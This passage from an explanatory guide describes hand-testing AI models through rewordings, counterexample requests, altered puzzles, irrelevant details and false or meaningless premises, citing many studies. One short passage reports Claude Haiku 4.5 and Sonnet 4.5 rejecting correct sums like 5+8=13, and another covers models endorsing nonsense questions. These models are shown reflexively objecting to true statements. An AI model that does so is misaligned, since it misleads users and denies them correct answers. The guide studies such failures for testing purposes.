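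Their most useful result for someone testing by hand is that a single rewording exposed only 30% of the problems that the full set showed to be unstable. Five rewordings exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. One rewording is therefore a weak test, though these shares would differ with stricter rewordings.

### When the grader is at fault

Sensitivity to wording first became well known through changes to a question's format, such as different punctuation or labels for the answer options. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that such trivial changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is out of date and a poor guide to current assistants.

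Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of the reported sensitivity to the grading method. They put questions from six benchmarks into 12 templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, without using a written reply. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded Gemma-2's full replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

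With the crude traditional grader, the ranking of models also changed more from one template to another. The average correlation between rankings under different templates was about 0.3 with this grader and 0.92 with the model grader, where 1 means the same order every time. On a mathematics benchmark, however, a more careful rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model grader's.

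Hua and colleagues also had people grade replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. They take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, which is fair for total scores. The other 27% matter more to someone who asks one question once, because at least one template changed the verdict even though people did the grading and the question itself stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% kept the same verdict under every template. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

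Better grading therefore removes many large swings in total scores, but not changes on individual questions. These changes appear here with human graders, and the October study by Faghih and colleagues found more of them than repeating the same wording would produce on its own.

Model graders are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that, on all four tasks tested, graders' verdicts agreed less across reworded instructions than across repeats of the same instructions. Agreement fell most when graders judged whether a text was coherent, and much less when they judged whether it was factual. A rewording test should therefore keep the grader's instructions fixed while the question changes.

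### Results from newer models

The October study compares GPT-5.4-Mini, released in 2026, with the small Qwen-3 1.7B on a test of calling software tools. Their average accuracy over all wordings was nearly the same. With five wordings per request, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to get all five right and 6.8 points less likely to get at least one right. It succeeded on fewer requests, but did so more consistently across wordings.

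*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ProtectionBench and reports that rewording its questions made little difference. In each question, the AI must choose which of two things to deal with first, for example a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285 prompts once, keeping every number, physical detail and option. Two other models checked the rewordings, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of these themselves and found no change of meaning.

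Each of four models then answered every rewording four times. None showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the person or animal first. GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first at least once on 40.1% of the prompts in both versions. The 95% margin on that comparison was about 8.6 percentage points either way, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Overall rates can also stay level while individual prompts change in opposite directions.

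*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) found larger shifts on a creative task. The original prompt asks a model to imagine a creature on an alien planet and describe it in detail. The score, from 0 to 10, counts the ways the creature differs from animals on Earth. The study tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five rewordings written by hand. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 with the original prompt and between 2.13 and 5.07 with the rewordings. The ranking of the models also changed, with a median correlation of 0.75 between pairs of wordings.

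Some of the change in scores probably comes from a change in meaning. Two of the rewordings replaced "creature" with the broader terms "organism" and "living being", and both raised every model's average score. An organism can be a plant or a microbe, which already differs from an animal in several ways that the score counts. The three rewordings that kept "creature" raised some models' scores and lowered others'. With the one closest to the original, "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet", the ranking of the models was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Chance also contributed, since each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording.

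The questions in ProtectionBench and AlienBench have no right answers, so their results cannot show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 gets a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. The trend among older models suggests that these two do so less often than the models in the July study. A tester who needs the rate for a current model will have to measure it on her own questions, using several strict rewordings of each and repeats of the original wording.

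## Asking the model for other answers, framings and counterexamples

Rewording a question doesn't change the correct answer, so a model can pass the test by repeating itself. When asked for alternatives, the model has to give something new. In the leap-year exchange, this led it to mention the exception for years ending in 00.

### Three ways to ask

A tester can ask for several answers in one reply, ask the same question in separate chats, or ask for arguments for and against an answer. Each method gives a different kind of evidence.

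Answers in one reply are not independent, because the earlier answers are part of the input for the later ones. Suppose a model gives 1912 as the year a bridge opened in 90% of new chats, and 1913 in the other 10%. Two separate chats will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). But if a tester asks for two possible years in one reply, she will almost always get two different years. She would get much the same reply from a model evenly split between the two. The list is useful for finding candidates to look up, but it doesn't show how often the model would give each answer in separate chats.

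Separate chats remove that influence, as long as the assistant's memory is off. But they still use the same model, so a mistake it learned in training can appear in every chat. Agreement among ten chats is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources.

An assistant asked to argue for an answer will usually do so, whether or not the answer is right. The tester learns little from how persuasive the case sounds or how many arguments it contains, since she can ask for five on each side and get them. The facts that each case depends on are more useful. The case that 1900 was a leap year depends on its being divisible by four, and the case against depends on the rule for years ending in 00, which she can look up to settle the question. It is best to ask for the two cases in matching words, without revealing an opinion, and in separate chats, because in the same chat the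 second case may only rebut the first.

She can also ask how else someone might read the question, and what the answer would be under each reading. For "Was 1900 a leap year?", a good reply would be that it was in the Julian calendar but not in the Gregorian. This is worth doing whenever separate chats give different answers, because the question may be ambiguous.

### Voting and measuring the spread

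*Self-consistency* means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common final answer, even if the reasoning differs between replies.

Voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 70% of chats. The majority answer from five chats will be right about 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of chats, the majority answer will be right about 16% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy is 50% with or without voting.

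Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If two of five replies give the right year and the other three each give a different wrong year, the right year wins with two votes. The majority-vote accuracy that Faghih and colleagues report would count this question as wrong, because it marks each reply right or wrong and takes the most common mark. Someone without an answer key can't mark the replies, so they can only vote on the answers.

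Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" more broadly, for any required relation between a model's answers to related questions, similar to the expected relations described earlier. They propose training models to satisfy such relations, but also using correct answers from an outside source to prevent trivial solutions such as answering "yes" to everything.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. The tester groups the replies by meaning, multiplies each group's share of the replies, p, by log₂(1/p), and adds the results to get the entropy in bits. It is zero if every reply means the same thing, and it rises as the replies spread over more groups. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can weight the replies by them, but simple counts are enough for a hand test.

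In an invented example, a tester asks four models, "In the Gregorian calendar, which was the first leap year after 1896?" She asks each model in eight separate chats. The correct answer is 1904.

| Model | Replies meaning 1904 | Replies meaning 1900 | Most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 1904 (right) | 0 bits |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1904 (right) | 0.81 bits |
| C | 2 | 6 | 1900 (wrong) | 0.81 bits |
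| D | 0 | 8 | 1900 (wrong) | 0 bits |

For model B, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The grouping matters because "1904" and "It was 1904, since 1900 was skipped" are the same answer. If the tester grouped replies by wording instead, any model whose eight replies were all worded differently would score 3 bits.

Models A and D have the same entropy, although A is always right and D is always wrong. Spread reveals errors that change from chat to chat, such as a guess at a date the model never learned or a slip in a long calculation, but not errors that recur every time, such as a common misconception, an out-of-date fact or a consistent misreading of the question. Wide spread does not prove an error, because a question such as "Name a leap year" has many right answers.

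Published entropy figures depend on how researchers grouped the answers. Faghih and colleagues sorted factual answers into three verdicts, so five different wrong names would all get the same verdict and have an entropy of zero. For the mathematics benchmarks, they also calculated entropy with each wrong number as a separate group, and found variation that the simpler grouping had hidden.

### Letting the model reword the question first

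Since models often answer one wording correctly and another wrongly, a user might get better answers by having the model reword the question before answering. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several rewordings, use them to understand what the user meant, and give one final answer, or say so if it did not know.

The table gives the results before and after the change. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of attempted answers that were right.

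| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % | Right when it answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
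| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

If only right answers count, the method improved performance for six of the seven models, as the researchers conclude. But for every 100 questions, GPT-3.5 gave about 3 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones, mostly because it stopped declining to answer. If a right answer earns one point, this change raises its score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.11 points. The ratio was even worse for Qwen-2.5 7B, which gave less than one extra right answer and 19 extra wrong ones per 100 questions.

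GPT-4.1 is the only clear success, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no increase in wrong ones. The researchers count only GPT-4o as a failure, because it gave fewer right answers. But it also gave far fewer wrong ones, so a cautious user might well prefer the new version.

The experiment compared only two prompts, so it doesn't show whether the rewordings or the other instructions made the difference. A third prompt with the same instructions but no rewording step would have helped to separate the two explanations. Anyone who tries the method should separately count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess.

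### Asking for a case where the advice fails

A model that gives general advice can also look for exceptions to it. The usual request is "Give a case where your advice fails." (A counterexample that the user supplies is a form of pushback, and tests something else.)

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim as a set of conditions and a statement that should be true whenever those conditions hold. A proposed counterexample is valid only if it meets the conditions and makes the statement false.

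The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a tester who tries only those forty values will find nothing wrong with the claim that it always gives a prime. But at n = 40 it gives 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The table checks this counterexample and three bad ones that a model might offer instead.

| Proposed case | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| n = 40 gives 1,681 | 1,681 = 41 × 41 | A valid counterexample |
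| n = 39 gives 7 × 229 | The formula gives 1,601, which is prime; 7 × 229 is 1,603 | An invented case |
| n = 4 gives 21, which is 3 × 7 | 21 comes from n² + n + 1; the claim's formula gives 61, which is prime | A case against a different claim |
| n = ½ gives 41.75 | The claim was plainly about whole numbers | A trivial exception |

A trivial exception can still be useful, because it shows that the claim left out a condition. The tester can add the condition and ask again. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = ½, and adding "for whole numbers" removes that exception without changing the intended meaning. Excluding n = 40 does not fix the claim, because it also fails at n = 41, which gives 41 × 43.

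The same checks work on everyday advice. Suppose a model advises a borrower with two loans to put spare money towards the one with the higher interest rate. The tester asks for a case where this fails, and the model describes a lender that charges for early repayment. The tester then checks the example with numbers. Paying £1,000 off an 8% loan saves about £80 in interest over a year, but a £100 fee turns that into a loss of £20. Paying the same amount off a 6% loan with no fee saves about £60. The exception is valid, and the borrower can check her loan agreement to see whether it applies.

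"Give a case where your advice fails" implies that such a case exists, so it is safer to add "or say that you know of none". The tester can also include a claim that she knows to be true, such as "n² + n is always even" for whole numbers n. Since n² + n = n(n + 1), and either n or n + 1 is even, any counterexample the model offers is wrong. Without a few true claims, the tester could mistake a model that objects to everything for one that evaluates claims carefully.

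*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) produces false claims by removing one condition from a proven theorem, which a tester can also do by hand. If the new claim is false, any counterexample must violate the removed condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply. For example, every year that is divisible by four and does not end in 00 is a leap year. Without the second condition the claim is false, and every counterexample ends in 00, as 1900 does. The tester still has to check that the new claim is false, since some conditions are unnecessary.

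If the model finds a valid exception, its original advice was too broad, and the user can correct it. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exists, and weaker still if the model is bad at finding exceptions.

### How well models find counterexamples

In early 2025, models were bad at finding counterexamples to faulty programs. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 faulty programs from programming contests and asked five models to find inputs on which they failed. Software checked that each input obeyed the rules of the problem, then compared the faulty program's output with that of a correct program. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, succeeded on at most 8.9% of the programs, or 9.3% when it could also see a correct program. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 49% of the same problems itself. The researchers had deliberately removed programs that random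 inputs could break, which left faults that were hard to find.

Some of the failures match those in the table above. When DeepSeek-R1 could not run code, 45 of its 324 attempts failed the check on the problem's rules. When it could run code, no attempts failed that check, but its success rate rose only from 5.8% to 8.6%, so valid inputs were easier to produce than inputs that exposed the fault.

The researchers also told the models to search systematically by writing a simple, slow program to supply the correct outputs. A search then ran until the faulty program gave a different output. On average, 35% of the attempts ended in a false counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own simple program was wrong. When the search used the official solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%. These results are a good reason not to rely on a model to check its own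 counterexamples.

CounterMATH, also from early 2025, tested models on university mathematics. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!*, took 1,216 statements from textbooks of counterexamples and asked models to judge whether each was true and explain why. OpenAI's o1-preview used examples in 55.8% of its answers, and 39.8% of its examples fully matched the textbook's. GPT-4o's figures were 44.7% and 19.7%. The match rates do not show how many examples were correct, because a false claim can have many counterexamples and one that differs from the textbook's may still be valid.

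*Learning to Disprove* avoids that problem by using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers translated CounterMATH into 1,058 formal problems and accepted an answer only if Lean verified the proof. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 problems with one attempt at each and 158 with nine. A pair of small models that the researchers trained for the task solved 222 with one attempt and 302 with nine. The model had to find a counterexample and write a formal proof, so a failure may have come from either step. Because the automatic translation introduced errors, the researchers report the number of problems solved instead of a success rate.

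By October 2026, models were proposing counterexamples to recently published conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro. Each later model received only the conjectures that the earlier ones had left unresolved. Together they proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures open. A new instance of the same model reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed. No mathematician checked the proposals, and the researchers warn that the solver and reviewer may make the same errors.

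Many of these counterexamples look like trivial exceptions, although the prompt had asked the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended. One was the trivial group, the simplest possible group, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". In the first two rounds, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as standard ones that a specialist would try first, and a significant share as exploiting a missing condition or other imprecision. Five of the six from the final round were harder to construct. The researchers point out that conjectures often rely on definitions elsewhere in the paper, or on assumptions that specialists leave unsaid. People leave even more unsaid in everyday advice, so a tester should write out the conditions before asking for an exception.

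The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that most of the famous problems models had solved called for an example or a counterexample. As a possible reason for the recent progress, he tentatively suggests that models can draw on many standard arguments and can make many failed attempts, which suits some ways of searching.

A good follow-up is to ask the model to try to prove the claim and see what goes wrong, which is one of the search methods that Gowers lists. This works on the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. A proof would have to rule out every possible divisor, including 41. But n² + n is n × (n + 1), so 41 divides the whole expression whenever it divides n or n + 1. The first such n above zero is 40, which is a counterexample.

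### Hard to find, quick to verify

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. It states that if such a map is reversible close to every point, it is reversible as a whole. The counterexample shows this is false for lists of three or more numbers.

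Two inputs with the same output are enough to show that a map is not reversible. The new map has three such inputs. Its third output number for an input (x, y, z) is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is easy to check by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0. The other two output numbers agree as well. The remaining step is a short calculation to show that the map is reversible close to every point.

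Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients in that calculation could be non-zero, and all of them have to come out as zero. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. Verification took almost no time by comparison. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check with the proof software Isabelle and is dated the day of the announcement.

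The same discovery shows how a model can be wrong about something it could help verify. A couple of days later, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found one. Its training data had presumably ended before July, so separate chats without a web search would probably have given the same wrong answer. A user who had the formula could instead have asked Claude for the outputs at the three points and checked the arithmetic line by line.

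## Writing questions whose obvious answer is wrong

Claude told Cook that nobody had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been true for decades and had only just become false. A tester can create the same situation on purpose with a counterintuitive question, which a model will get wrong if it relies on the usual answer and overlooks what is different about the question.

A tester can alter a familiar puzzle so that its known answer no longer holds, add an irrelevant detail to a sound problem, or build a question on a false or meaningless premise. She can also leave a practical constraint unstated, as in Jo's question about walking or driving to a car wash. In each case, she needs an ordinary version of the question for comparison so she can tell whether the twist caused a wrong answer.

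### Altering a familiar puzzle

The tester starts with a puzzle that the model already answers correctly, finds the condition the answer depends on, and changes that condition. The old answer should then be clearly wrong, and different enough from the new one that the tester can tell which of them a reply gives.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people's first answer for the price of the ball is 10p, but the correct answer is 5p, because the bat then costs £1.05. Deleting the words "more than the ball" makes 10p correct, because the bat then costs £1.

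| Version | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together. The bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? | 5p | 5p |
| Altered | A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together. The bat costs £1. How much does the ball cost? | 10p | 5p |
| Altered, in a new setting | A rucksack and its rain cover weigh 2.2 kg together. The rucksack weighs 2 kg. How much does the cover weigh? | 200 g | 100 g |

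She asks each version several times, each time in a new conversation. A model that answers 5p to both of the first two versions has probably reused the old solution. This puzzle is too famous to be a good test of a current model, but the same steps work on other puzzles.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles from the internet so that the trick was gone. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times. The models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

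The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. A shorter extract often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Genuine riddles right, % | Altered riddles right, % | Riddles completed almost word for word, % |
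|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Across all nine models, the more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models were recalling answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, and their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart. A model that has memorized a riddle can evidently still detect a change to it.

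Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered ones. They got 80.5% of the altered riddles right, but only 50.5% of the genuine ones. The comparison with models is not quite even, because the researchers excluded the eight replies from people who already knew the riddle. The human results therefore do not show whether somebody who knows the joke about the horse would also answer too quickly.

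The wording may also have misled the models. Many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which implies that something needs explaining. The researchers reply that a model should judge from the content whether a trick is needed, and most people did so. According to the paper, no model used a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The scores therefore reflect quick answers, and a model that reasons first might do much better.

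*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for that. It tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The models had been nearly perfect on the originals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best on the altered puzzles with 59.7%. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

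Warning the models helped only a little. The researchers told five small open models, among other instructions, not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. The best of the five, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%.

Not all of the 149 altered questions are easy. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. In the familiar version the river is frozen, but here the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model that answers incorrectly may have recalled the frozen river, or may just have failed to solve a new trick question.

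### Moving the puzzle to a new setting

A model that answers an altered puzzle wrongly may have recalled the original, or it may be unable to do the reasoning that the altered version requires. To find out which, the tester can keep the logic of the altered puzzle and change everything that would identify it, as with the rucksack above. If the model fails on the bat and ball but succeeds on the rucksack, it can do the subtraction, and the familiar text probably misled it. If it fails on both, it may be unable to solve the problem, or the question may be unclear.

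*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on "unpuzzles", its term for well-known puzzles with the difficulty taken out. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three.

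The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The version in the new setting has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team, so everyone can end up supporting Chelsea.

OpenAI's o1 answered the altered chameleon puzzle correctly, but its argument was invalid. It reused the method from the original puzzle, found that the method no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour was possible. Failing to rule out an outcome doesn't prove that it's possible. Pairing off the two equal groups would have proved it, but o1 never mentioned this. A tester who graded only the final answer would have missed the mistake.

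Across the full set of 97 puzzles, all ten models did worse on the altered versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers moved 64 of the altered puzzles to new settings and tested nine models on them. Six are shown here.

| Model | Original, % | Altered, % | Altered, in a new setting, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
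| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new settings, which supports the explanation that the familiar text had misled them. GPT-4o still got 48% of the questions wrong in a new setting, so the familiar text was not the only problem. o3's five-point gain is about three questions and could easily be chance. The new versions may also have been slightly clearer. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted them, although people checked and sometimes edited the drafts.

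### Adding an irrelevant detail

For this type of question, the tester takes a problem that the model can solve and adds a fact that does not affect the answer. The fact should concern the same things as the problem and contain a number, so that the model may use it in an extra step. A second version with a neutral fact shows whether any extra sentence would have caused the same error.

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
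|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon. How many rolls does she make in total? | 65 | None |
| Distracting detail | A baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon. Six of the afternoon rolls are darker than the others. How many rolls does she make in total? | 65 | 59 |
| Neutral detail | A baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon. She has owned the bakery for six years. How many rolls does she make in total? | 65 | None |

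The best-known test of this kind is part of GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They reported that adding one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65%, and concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

The main part of GSM-Symbolic changed only the names and numbers in 100 problems, and it also reported a drop in accuracy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this part with 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some of the remaining differences, so it is a good idea to keep the numbers about the same size when altering a problem. The 2026 paper did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so that result still stands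 for the models of the time.

Mirzadeh's group never released the questions with irrelevant clauses. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, rebuilt the set and added a control version with neutral clauses of the same length. They then examined the internal workings of Llama-3.3-70B as it solved the problems, and traced its failures to the stage at which it settles on which operations to use, before it fills in the numbers. In the bakery example, the mistake would be deciding to subtract. When the researchers strengthened a small group of the model's internal components, it solved about half of the problems it had failed.

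Stronger models now seem to lose little accuracy to irrelevant details in English. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems as GSM-Symbolic, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting context. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 89.8% and 92.9% on logic problems with different amounts of irrelevant information. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) put superfluous steps in a worked solution that the model had to continue, rather than in the question, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy.

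The losses are much larger in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% on school mathematics problems with just two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, and the best of them was Qwen 3-8B, a fairly small model. The most damaging details gave quantities for someone or something other than the subject of the question. In the bakery example, that could be the number of rolls a second baker made. Anyone who uses a model in a language other than English should run this test in that language.

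### Building on a false premise

A false premise is an untrue statement that the question takes for granted. A meaningless premise combines real terms in a way that makes no sense. For either kind, the tester should also write a sound twin, a question with nearly the same wording but a true, meaningful premise.

| Question | Premise | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why is 1900 a leap year in the Gregorian calendar? | False | It isn't, because 1900 ends in 00 and 400 does not divide it. |
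| Why is 2000 a leap year in the Gregorian calendar? | Sound | 400 divides 2000. |
| How should I change the viscosity of my loan repayments if interest rates rise? | Meaningless | Repayments have no viscosity; did you mean their size or timing? |
| How should I change the size of my loan repayments if interest rates rise? | Sound | It depends on the type of loan and what you can afford. |

The twins, like the true claims in a test of counterexamples, show whether a model objects to everything. Some models object to true statements. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that it rejected most correct sums of small numbers in this way, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many of them.

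BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, is a benchmark of meaningless questions. Its second version, from 2026, has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with 13 techniques such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models grade each reply. According to Gostev's account for Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, a reply is graded green if it identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage, amber if it notes some problems but still works with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid and answers confidently.

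Claude Sonnet 4.6 led those results with 91% green replies. GPT-5.4 had 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. On 7 May 2026, Gostev added GPT-5.5's chat version to *BullshitBench v2*, the project page he publishes as petergpt. The model gave 34 green, 39 amber and 27 red replies. Developers have released newer models since, so these figures are a poor guide to the current ranking.

To get the green grade, a model must notice the nonsense and refuse to build on it. A reply that notices the nonsense but still builds on it can get red, the lowest grade. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, from the independent blog Ashita Orbis, gives the example of a question that used the invented legal term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard term, then defined it and constructed a way to score it. All three graders marked the reply red.

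Ashita Orbis searched 3,242 red replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the share to about 25%, but those words were more common in red replies than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected the nonsense. Upgrading the 194 replies to amber would raise the average for Anthropic's models from 1.352 to 1.364 and for OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, on a scale from 0 to 2. Replies that point out the nonsense but answer anyway therefore explain almost none of the gap between the two companies.

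There is also a good argument for the strict grading, which Ashita Orbis accepts. Suppose someone asks about an invented medical condition, and the reply calls the term unusual but then gives a treatment plan. The user may well follow the plan, and the remark about the term doesn't help her unless it makes clear that the condition may not exist.

A larger weakness is that BullshitBench contains no sound questions. It is best read as a measure of how often a model clearly rejects a bad premise, because it can't distinguish good judgement from a general tendency to object. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave green replies to at least 74% of the nonsense questions, but it is also one of the models that rejected correct sums. That fault may be confined to simple arithmetic, but a set of only nonsense questions would never have revealed it.

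Turning on a reasoning mode often lowered scores. Gostev suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings and found that more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Scores tended to fall when reasoning made the replies longer, which the blog attributes to grading rules that penalise thorough answers. But a model that accepts a nonsensical question has more to write about, so accepting the question may cause both the long reply and the low score.

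The graders also disagreed fairly often. They agreed on roughly 80% of replies by Gostev's count and were unanimous on 70% by Ashita Orbis's stricter count. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the middle grade to only about 5% of replies, while the other two gave it to around 20%.

When testing by hand, it is better to record separately whether the reply clearly states what is wrong with the premise and whether it then relies on that premise anyway. A reply that corrects the user and then answers the nearest sensible question should pass. The tester should also decide in advance how to grade metaphorical readings. For example, the "viscosity" of loan repayments could reasonably mean how hard they are to change, and a reply that openly states this interpretation should not count as accepting a false premise.

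### Checking the question

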